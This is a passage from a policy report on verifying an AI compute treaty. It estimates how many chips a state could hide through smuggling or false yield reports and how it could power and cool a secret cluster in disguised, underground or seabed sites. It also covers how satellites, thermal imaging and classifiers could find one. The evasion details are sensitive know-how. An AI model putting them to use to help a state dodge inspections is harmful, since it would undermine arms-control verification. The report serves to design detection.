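The export controls were also easier to evade than a treaty's tracking system should be. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen said that smugglers knew when inspections were coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines, so inspectors would find the numbers they expected. Inspectors who arrived unannounced and checked the chips electronically would be harder to fool.

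The smuggling record should worry treaty designers in other ways. Smugglers got hundreds of thousands of chips past a government that was trying to stop them, through ports and warehouses they didn't control. A state hiding chips on its own territory would control the customs service, police and company registers. Beijing may already be helping the smugglers. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* cites reporting that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has made getting around the controls a national priority. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the amount smuggled, 290,000 H100e, is nearly three times the size of a 100,000 H100e cluster.

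Investigators have also usually discovered smuggling late. In the Supermicro case, a long time passed between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the front company and the public indictment. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals, so investigators learn about past smuggling more easily than they stop it. Late discovery could be good enough if the agreed limit is high, but not if it is so low that a state can exceed it in days.

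### Undercounted factories

A state with its own chip industry could misreport what its factories make instead of smuggling chips. China is the obvious example. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot move beyond a seven-nanometer process because export controls keep it from getting newer equipment. In 2025 American officials estimated that Huawei, which relies on SMIC, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Other public estimates were as high as 400,000.

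To test how much Huawei's output could matter, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed it would be far higher: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. CFR concludes that China cannot catch up by making more of its own chips. That may be right about a commercial race, but a secret program doesn't have to match Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910C is roughly comparable to an H100, so diverting 5% of the two million chips CFR assumed for 2026 would supply a cluster of about 100,000 H100e. At the lower estimate of 200,000 chips a year, 5% would supply only 10,000.

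Low yield is one reason output is limited. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and making fine circuits with older lithography machines takes extra steps, each of which can introduce defects. A low or uncertain yield also makes it easier to hide chips. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each, and 40% of the chips work, giving 240,000 good chips. If the factory reports a yield of 35%, it can declare 210,000 and keep 30,000, and the five-point difference would not look suspicious on paper. The MIRI team proposes putting cameras and inspectors in the factory, counting components at each stage and verifying that rejected chips are destroyed.

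High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other limit, and inspectors can use it as a check. Chinese companies were not yet mass-producing HBM in 2025, so Huawei depended on stockpiles and imports. If each of the 30,000 hidden chips needed five stacks of memory, as an H100 does, the state would also have to leave 150,000 stacks out of the accounts. This check will weaken once China makes HBM in quantity, because the same government could then misreport both the chips and the memory.

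A secret factory would avoid the inspectors altogether, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today for frontier AI chips. The plants are too large and complex, and the equipment comes from too few suppliers. Keeping the factory small wouldn't help much, because the difficulty is in having a working plant at all. At the yield in the example, 100,000 chips would take only about 4,200 wafers, and a large plant can process tens of thousands a month. A declared factory with false books is therefore a much more realistic source than a hidden one. Inspectors would also have to watch lines that make advanced phone processors, since a company could switch some of them to AI chips.

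Covert chip factories would become more feasible if the limit fell so low that training on older, simpler chips could exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even then, a factory would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

### Gaming cards

A state could also pool consumer graphics cards, which people buy in the millions for video games and which most proposals would not track. A high-end card has perhaps a sixth of an H100's speed in 16-bit training work, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 60,000 cards on speed alone. In practice it would take more, because the cards have less memory and slow connections, and each would spend more of its time waiting for data from the others.

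A program of any size would have to buy gaming cards in bulk and modify them, which a MIRI researcher thinks would be especially easy to detect. The MIRI draft would also restrict exports of some non-AI chips. Gaming cards look like a poor way to build a frontier model, but they could be enough to exceed a low limit. At 10% of their peak speed, 6,000 cards would pass MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about four months.

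### How many chips could stay hidden

Three published estimates put a number on the chips that might escape the count.

| Estimate | Chips outside the count | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 H100e | Governments carry out MIRI's full monitoring scheme |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips | One party holds every chip that outsiders cannot trace |
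| *AI 2040* | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute | China begins diverting chips a year before the deal |

The first estimate is openly a guess. The researcher, who helped write the MIRI draft, says nobody knows the true number. The range covers both chips hidden before the agreement and pooled non-AI chips. The top of the range would presumably be higher if inspections were weaker than MIRI proposes.

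Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips to put a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips as the upper bound. The largest hidden cluster is probably far smaller, because most of the untraced chips are likely to belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into.

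However, the bound could also be too low when a state is hiding the chips, because a chip's owner can be known when its location isn't. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the world's AI chips, in a project that covered only the largest sites. A government could order a well-known company to hand over some of its chips, and Epoch AI's figures would still list them as traced.

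The third estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 about a verified deal between the United States and China. *AI 2040* assumes competent enforcement by the United States and a competent diversion effort by China. It gives an 80% chance that China could set aside between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. Washington might still strongly suspect the program but be unable to prove it. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, reports that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

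The range also fits another of the scenario's assumptions. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the scenario as having about 99% of AI compute in large data centers that governments could declare, which leaves around 1% elsewhere.

The same percentage amounts to far more chips if the deal begins later. With a world stock of about 20 million H100e, roughly the level at the end of 2025, the *AI 2040* range is 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, well within MIRI's range. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, so the same percentages give 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario assumes a secret project with around 500,000.

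Together, the estimates make a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e plausible for China under an agreement signed soon, but a stock of a million is hard to believe. That judgment will soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a state can always hide about half a percent of the world's stock, it can hide far more with each year that governments wait to sign an agreement.

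### Failure and ageing

Chips wear out with use, and once an agreement cuts off new supplies, the state could not order replacements for its hidden chips without drawing attention. The MIRI researcher therefore expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, but knows of no good estimates of how long AI chips last.

Chip failures would hardly matter in a single training run. If 10% of chips failed each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 8,000 during a 290-day run, and the state could set aside that many spares. But after five years of use at that failure rate, only 59,000 of the original 100,000 would still work, or 77,000 if 5% failed each year. Chips kept switched off in a warehouse would probably last longer, so a state could store them until it needed them.

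If the world's total stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a hidden stock that began at 1% of it would fall to 0.16% after two years. This would matter if the other parties were still building bigger legal clusters and the state wanted to keep up with them. If the agreement capped chip production, the hidden share would fall slowly or not at all. In either case, the old chips could still train a model above a fixed limit as well as before.

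Training methods improve roughly threefold a year, which helps the state. Restrictions on research might slow this improvement a great deal, but if 10% of the chips fail each year, methods need to improve by only about 11% a year to keep the shrinking stock as useful as it was at the start.

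## Housing, powering and cooling a hidden cluster

A state that has collected 100,000 H100s still has to house, power and cool them. The leading data centers of mid-2024 were about this size, according to Epoch AI, so the engineering is familiar. But companies built those data centers openly, wherever power was available.

### The power budget

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that the ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies in its server draw another 575 watts per chip. Switches, storage and other equipment add about 10%. The building needs power too, mostly for cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that, at peak, a whole facility draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment if a company like Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise.

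| What draws the power | Per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 0.7 kW | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 1.3 kW | 130 MW |
| All computing equipment | 1.4 to 1.5 kW | 140 to 150 MW |
| Whole facility, with cooling | 1.7 to 2.1 kW | 170 to 210 MW |

Over a year this comes to about 1.6 terawatt-hours, which would cost some $124 million at the American price Patel and Nishball use. The servers alone cost more than $4 billion, so electricity is a minor expense. The consumption is also tiny for a country like China, which uses around 10,000 terawatt-hours a year. But the load would be large locally, at three or four times the 50 MW that Epoch AI compares to the needs of a small city such as Albany.

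Nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat, because they do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kW for an eight-chip H100 server and a heat output of 34,804 BTU per hour, which is 10.2 kW in different units.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 12,500 servers. NVIDIA's servers need at least 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for each kilowatt, which comes to about 9,400 cubic meters per second for the whole cluster. The same air can circulate inside the building, but the heat has to get out. Removing it would take roughly the same equipment as one of Google's buildings in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI estimates that together the towers can remove about 210 MW.

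The servers and network equipment would fill about 3,900 racks. In 2024, Patel and Nishball knew of no single data center building with 150 MW available for a new cluster, so developers spread clusters over several buildings on a campus. Each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, now has about 147 MW, so one or two modern buildings would be enough.

### What newer chips save

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of the best AI chips had doubled every two years. At Google's Omaha site, each building holds newer chips than the last. The first, from 2024, uses about 2 kW per H100e, and the newest, which opened around June 2026, uses about 0.7 kW. The site as a whole averages 1.2 kW, and the projections in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* imply 0.44 kW by late 2028.

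| Hardware | Computing equipment per H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1.4 to 1.5 kW | 140 to 150 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 kW | 119 MW |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 0.88 kW | 88 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 85 MW |
| Google Omaha, late 2028 (projected) | 0.44 kW | 44 MW |

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 100 to 120 MW, including cooling, if it used the chips in Colossus 2. That is about three-fifths of what 100,000 H100s would need. The figures for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's overview of the largest sites, and those for Eagle Mountain come from its *Meta Eagle Mountain*.

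The latest chips need still less. NVIDIA expects a 100 MW site to hold 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which went into full production in 2026. They would match about 160,000 H100s in 16-bit format, so 100,000 H100e would take 62 MW and roughly 340 racks. In 8-bit format, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use, the same cluster would take only 28 MW. These are a manufacturer's figures for a site built and managed to its own design, and a secret site would probably be less efficient.

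The power savings depend on which chips the state hid. A stock of H100s set aside in 2026 will still need 150 MW in 2030. China's H20s would need much more, because it takes about seven of them to match one H100's speed.

Newer chips help a violator most when the ceiling is low. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could pass MIRI's ceiling in three days, and if it were built from Rubins, it would need about 6 MW and 35 racks, which would fit in a single room. But a million H100e would need about 620 MW even with Rubins, and around 2,000 MW with H100s.

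Newer servers also lose most of their heat to liquid instead of air. Liquid carries away about 90% of the heat from a 135 kW rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 chips, according to Lenovo Press. NVIDIA's Rubin racks accept coolant as warm as 45°C, so outdoor air can cool the coolant in most climates without refrigeration. The site then needs less machinery and power for cooling, but it still has to release just as much heat for every megawatt the chips draw.

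### Sources of power

The national grid is the simplest source of power. A connection of this size needs high-voltage lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. American substations usually stand in the open, but Epoch AI notes that in China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, although the cables coming out of it remain visible.

Training also makes a data center's power demand jump and fall within milliseconds, because the chips calculate in step and then pause to exchange data. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and Nishball's work, cites a Google chart showing swings of about 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data center and 15 MW at an AI data center. Grid engineers might well notice these swings, but in a secret program they would work for the violating state or under its authority, so foreign governments would need access to the engineers'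 measurements to detect the training this way.

A state could avoid a new grid connection by putting a generator on an existing factory's side of the electricity meter, where the utility doesn't record its output. Columbia Business School reports that American developers are already turning to on-site power because of long waits for the grid. Heavy industry offers the best cover because it already uses so much electricity. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 100,000 tonnes a year draws around 160 MW. If a cluster took over that supply, the power lines would look the same, but shipments of ore and metal would stop. If the smelter kept running, the cluster would need the extra generator and fuel to run it.

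Gas turbines can run wherever there is a pipeline. Epoch AI can pick them out in satellite images of the Abilene site. American operators also need air-quality permits for them, and the applications often include blueprints. A secret program would publish no permits, but its turbines would still have exhaust stacks and a gas supply. They would also add to the site's heat, since a turbine that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 225 MW of heat while generating 150 MW of power.

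Hydropower needs no fuel deliveries and has no exhaust. A state can't hide a dam, but it can use one that has existed for decades and divert some of its output before it reaches the wider grid. To detect this, outsiders would have to notice that the dam was supplying less power to the grid than the river's flow suggested. But output can fall in the dry season, which would be a problem for a 290-day training run.

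A naval-sized reactor could run for years without refueling, far from any pipeline or power line. Russia's floating power station *Akademik Lomonosov* supplies up to 70 MW of electricity from two reactors derived from those on icebreakers. That is less than half of what 100,000 H100s need, but it could be enough to run Rubin chips with the same total computing speed. Few countries can build such reactors, and intelligence services already watch the shipyards and fuel plants involved. A reactor turns at most about a third of its heat into electricity, so it would release at least twice as much heat as the chips it powers.

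### Keeping the cluster running

Large clusters break down often. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Patel and Nishball get a similar figure from network failures alone. If each link fails once in five years on average, a new cluster with 100,000 links will have its first failure after about 26 minutes.

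Software deals with most of these interruptions. Meta reported that only three of the 419 required significant manual work to restart training. Operators usually switch in a spare server and continue from the last saved copy of the model. If that copy is 99 steps old and each step takes two seconds, a cluster of 100,000 chips loses the work one chip would do in 229 days. Copying the current state from other chips' memory instead reduces the loss to about four days.

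But the broken server stays broken until a technician repairs it. Common faults include defective memory, overheated network cards and dust on optical fibers. Patel and Nishball write that a repair takes several hours at best and often days, and that one failed link can disable all eight chips in a server. If one interruption in five disabled a server permanently, a cluster that nobody could enter would lose about a fifth of its chips during a 290-day run. It would lose them considerably faster than through chip wear alone, because cables, cards and switches fail too.

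### Four kinds of site

| Site | Construction | Heat disposal | Maintenance | Known precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised industrial building | Months, mostly indoors | Roof units or cooling towers | Easy | xAI's converted factory, which was not secret |
| Military compound | A year or more, in view of satellites | The same equipment behind a guarded fence | Easy | Secretive bases, none known to hold an AI cluster |
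| Underground facility | Years, or less in an existing mine | Pipes or shafts to the surface, or nearby water | Manageable | Command bunkers and commercial data centers |
| Seabed | Special pods, ships and cables | Surrounding seawater | Very hard | Small commercial and experimental pods |

xAI's Memphis conversion is the best evidence that an industrial building can hold a frontier cluster. Patel and Nishball thought it a sign of how scarce suitable power had become that a developer would resort to an old factory. For a secret program, the same choice would have the advantage that trucks, workers and a large electricity supply belong at a factory.

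The cooling equipment is harder to explain. Modern AI data centers usually need so much of it that it surrounds the building or covers the roof. However, some factories have similar equipment, and Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks draw more power. People living nearby may also wonder about a supposed factory that never seems to sell anything.

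A military compound has a good reason to keep people out. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that China was building a complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. According to Asia Times's summary of the report, work on the 1,500-acre site began in mid-2024, and satellite images showed at least 100 cranes. Guards turned away the newspaper's reporters, and according to AsiaNews (2025) the authorities banned drones and photographs. Western intelligence analysts think the site will be a wartime command center with fortified bunkers, but Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, thinks it looks more like an administrative complex or a large training base.

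No public evidence shows AI computing at the Beijing complex. The complex matters here because outsiders noticed its construction within months but still disagreed about its purpose. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need only one or two of the many buildings on a site that size.

Other Chinese bases have also attracted attention while under construction. *China's Area 51 Is Undergoing A Massive Expansion* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes rapid building at a remote flight-test base near Lop Nur, where large new hangars suggest that a particular type of aircraft may soon arrive. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) reports a sprawling web of new military sites photographed by satellites. *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* (Federation of American Scientists) identified missile silos under construction even though they were inside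 solid buildings and what looked like tents or inflated domes.

These cases are evidence that a state is unlikely to be able to build a large new compound unseen. They are weaker evidence that anyone would recognize a data center inside it, since hangars and silos have distinctive shapes, while a server hall can look like a warehouse. The public record also leaves out any sites that nobody found.

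### Underground

China has put important facilities underground before. According to Asia Times, Chinese state television reported in 2017 that the army's command headquarters is 100 meters down in the hills west of Beijing. In 2000, Pike's *Yuquan Shan Mountain* had already located the main command bunker in the same hills. The location of such a site can evidently become known, although that doesn't reveal everything inside it.

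A command post needs far less power than a frontier cluster. Heat would be the main difficulty with running 150 MW of servers in a tunnel, because rock conducts it so slowly that it would penetrate only several meters during a 290-day training run. If the tunnel walls could stay 30°C above their natural temperature, typical rock would need about nine square kilometers of wall area to absorb the heat from the run. The builders would have to remove the heat some other way.

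Air shafts and cooling towers could remove the heat, but they would be visible on the surface. Cooling with river or sea water is less conspicuous. A modest river could supply 3.6 cubic meters of water per second, enough to carry away 150 MW while warming by 10°C, but this would leave warm water downstream. Norway's Lefdal data center, in a former olivine mine, already uses fjord water for cooling, and Tencent has a data center in tunnels in the hills of Guizhou.

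Digging is slow and produces heaps of rock, so an existing mine would save a lot of work. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could disguise the construction as mining or civil engineering and generate power off the grid. Technicians could walk in to replace parts, which is a large advantage over a seabed site.

### The seabed

A state might put a cluster on the seabed because the sea would hide it and cool its chips. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100e. They assumed sealed 2 MW pods linked to shore by cables. The cluster would need 75 to 100 pods, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares.

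Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and they drew only 240 kW. Highlander, a Chinese company, runs commercial underwater pods off Hainan. Its newer site near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026, but part of it stands above the water.

Power and cooling would be easier to arrange than networking. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, and submarine cables routinely carry a gigawatt or more. Natick used only 3% of its power for cooling at a depth of 11 meters. Copper cables between racks reach only about three meters, and cheaper optical cables about 50, so engineers would have to pack the pods tightly and connect hundreds of switches precisely. Teague and colleagues consider this expensive but solvable.

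Their main objection is maintenance. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the pod held dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump a cable. But those servers had no AI chips, and nitrogen would not prevent the optical faults that affect large clusters. Technicians would have to raise a pod to fix anything in it. Subsea Cloud, a company that designs underwater pods, advertises retrieval in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale. A state could instead install many spare chips and links, but that would take a lot of money and time.

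If it did get the cluster running, other countries would struggle to find it by its heat. Teague and colleagues estimate the slowest current that would keep the warming within natural variation:

$$v = \frac{P}{c \times \Delta T \times w \times d}$$

Here $P$ is the heat released, $c$ the energy needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree, $\Delta T$ the warming, $w$ the width of the cluster and $d$ the depth of water that mixes with the heated water. For 200 MW, a warming of 0.3°C, a width of 100 meters and a depth of 10 meters, the formula gives a current speed of 0.17 meters per second. Coastal currents are usually faster. In calm water, a cluster releasing 150 MW could warm the surface by 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer, so a lake or sheltered bay would be a poor hiding place.

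Listening for the cluster works slightly better. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and a floating sensor might pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. That would normally mean placing sensors in the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so someone would have to confirm the source, probably with an underwater drone and active sonar. An alert coastal state could detect the drone. Teague and colleagues therefore want agreements to provide for seabed sensors or regular surveys, and note that refusing them would arouse suspicion.

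The other side has a better chance of detecting the project during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the pods require similar skills. Around 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Satellites can track the ships and monitor the yards. A state might escape notice during construction if it finished the work before an agreement began or passed it off as a commercial project, but repair ships would have to keep returning to the site.

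Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide a cluster on land than underwater. An ordinary industrial building can receive equipment in normal shipments, staff can come and go without attracting attention, and there is little outdoor work compared with the ships and cranes needed to install pods underwater. They accept that the finished building may be easier to detect than pods under 35 meters of water, but they think the difficulty of hiding underwater construction matters more.

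## What satellites and power records can reveal

A disguised building on land still needs cooling equipment and a large power supply, and some of this equipment usually stands outdoors. Analysts already use satellite pictures of it to find and measure commercial data centers. Epoch AI does this for the largest AI sites and publishes its method, so outsiders can check how much of each estimate comes from the pictures and how much is guesswork.

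### How analysts find a data center

Epoch AI usually learns about sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then searches for the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a large bare patch with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Looking for one site can also turn up others, as when the analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

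Free satellite images are good enough for this first stage. Each pixel in an image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites covers ten meters by ten, which is too coarse to show a cooling fan but detailed enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Old images stay in a public archive, so if a building arouses suspicion years later, an analyst can see when work on it began, even if the state finished it before signing an agreement.

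Analysts need high-resolution images, which they buy from commercial satellite companies, to tell a data center from a warehouse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can identify a data center's main features at a resolution of 50 centimeters. They look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation, all together. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. At 30 centimeters or better, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit.

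Pictures taken during construction, before the roof goes on, may also show from the foundations how many rows of racks the hall will hold. American developers apply for air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the applications list the number of generators and the power each supplies. For a secret site, analysts would have only the pictures and any information from human sources.

### From fans to megawatts

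To turn a picture into a power estimate, Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The power of the computing equipment is then

$$\text{computing power draw} = \frac{\text{heat removed per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

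The overhead is slightly above 1, because the cooling also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies.

Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for the Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out to 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions. Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. Product specifications imply that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118%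 of that figure. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same data.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Estimating computing speed from megawatts is harder, because satellite images don't show the chips. Epoch AI infers the type of chip from who owns the building and what that company has been buying, but it would have little of this information about a secret site. Computing equipment that draws 150 MW could be 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent of 340,000 H100s at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued in 2024 that chip numbers, chip types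 and power use are difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees about the chips but thinks broad estimates of capacity are possible. A broad estimate would often be enough for a treaty, since an undeclared 150 MW data center would justify an inspection whichever chips it held.

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025. By August 2026, it listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

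Epoch AI's tripling of its coverage in a year from mostly public sources is impressive. But its search begins with announcements and news, so it mainly finds data centers that nobody is hiding, and the 46% figure doesn't measure its chance of finding a secret site. Most of the data centers it finds are in the United States, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing. The other 54% probably also consists largely of ordinary data centers that no one has looked up yet.

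### When pictures contradicted the official account

The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite pictures could add at two known sites. The first was in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in October 2024. A Sentinel-2 picture from the day before the announcement supported Khazna's claim that work had started. In April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But a picture taken 18 days earlier shows large areas of bare ground without foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule was also slipping. It had planned to open the data center in the third quarter of 2025, and later planned to finish only a first phase by December 2026.

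The second site was xAI's converted factory in Memphis. Permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines there, but by April 2025 photographs from a specially commissioned airplane flight showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite picture from October 2025 shows 12, within a later allowance of 15 permanent ones. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite pictures could also have revealed the violation, though nobody had used them that way at the time.

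Both cases are encouraging for checking declared data centers, where inspectors can compare the pictures with an official account. They are less relevant to finding a hidden cluster, because the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even a very large data center without knowing its location, since the buildings may be too generic. It also found that satellite images are much better for tracking construction than for showing what happens afterwards, when little changes outside except the cars in the parking lot.

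### Heat, radar and vibration

Infrared images can show whether the equipment is running if the resolution is high enough. A pixel from the thermal camera on Landsat-8, an American government satellite, is 100 meters across and covers five times the area of a 2,000-square-meter building that could hold 10,000 H100s. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters. It would cover the same building with about 160 pixels, enough to tell a hot row of cooling units from the roof beside it, and it works at night.

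SatVu (2025), the company behind HotSat-2, had earlier released a thermal image at that resolution showing the cooling systems and substations at a bitcoin mining company's site in Rockdale, Texas. A hall full of AI chips would probably look much the same in infrared, because AI chips and bitcoin mining machines both turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking a building's temperature over time. A data center whose chips run around the clock under constant cooling may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, while a factory that works a single shift would cool down at night. This would rule out many ordinary buildings but not smelters or chemical plants, which also run continuously.

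Drones can get closer than satellites. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* examined a 50 MW building with a reported startup date of October 2025 and found the rooftop cooling units in place but uniformly cold, so the building was not yet operating. In Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*, thermal drone footage appears to show 25 gas generators running without permits at a site in New Jersey. However, drones and airplanes need access to the airspace, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a government can refuse it. A state is therefore much better placed than a company to prevent this closer imaging.

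Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work through cloud and in the dark. Teague and colleagues note that analysts already use radar and optical satellite images to follow construction and activity at shipyards. Over a cloudy region, radar could reveal a new building or substation that an optical satellite missed. But radar doesn't measure heat, and a server hall and a factory of the same shape would look alike. The Federation of American Scientists still lists radar images of data centers as a subject for future research.

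If an underground cluster used river or sea water for cooling, satellites might detect the warm water it released. They have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea. But a plant of that size releases around 80 times as much heat as a 150 MW cluster, so the cluster's plume would be far fainter.

Ground sensors may work better for underground sites. Scher and Thiergart say that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, and once a site is running, seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, because someone first has to place them near the site. A state might also evade them by damping the vibrations.

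### Searching without a tip

If no announcement or informant points to a site, someone has to search whole regions. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometer, so covering China once would cost at least $144 million at list prices. A government could afford that, and the large powers have their own satellites. Examining the images is a bigger problem than getting them.

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is an attempt to automate this with a program that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

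These results support the idea that large sites are easier to recognize, but they don't show the exact size below which detection starts to fail. The largest site the program missed was 3.2 MW, so that size might be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four sites is also a small sample, since a program that could find half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret without the number of large sites tested. If ten were tested, the program could still miss a quarter of such sites in general, while a perfect score on a hundred would suggest that it misses no more than about 3%.

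Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, meaning the share of ordinary buildings that it wrongly marks as data centers. In a search of a whole country, that rate matters at least as much as the share of real sites it finds. The number of suspects is

$$\text{suspects} = T \times d + (B - T) \times f$$

where $B$ is the number of buildings examined, $T$ the number of secret sites among them, $d$ the share of those sites that the program detects, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Suppose a state has 100,000 buildings that could hold a cluster, three of them do, and the program detects all three. All of these numbers are assumptions, as are the rates in the table.

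| False-alarm rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Total suspects | Chance that a suspect is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 3,003 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,003 | 1 in 334 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 103 | 1 in 34 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 13 | 1 in 4 |

A very crude search might produce roughly the 3% rate. In a U.S. government survey, 3% of commercial buildings no larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, so a program that flagged every one with a tower would have about that rate in the United States. A better program would also use the size of the cooling equipment. A 10,000 H100e cluster would need tall towers or a large chiller plant beside a small building, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this combination would stand out.

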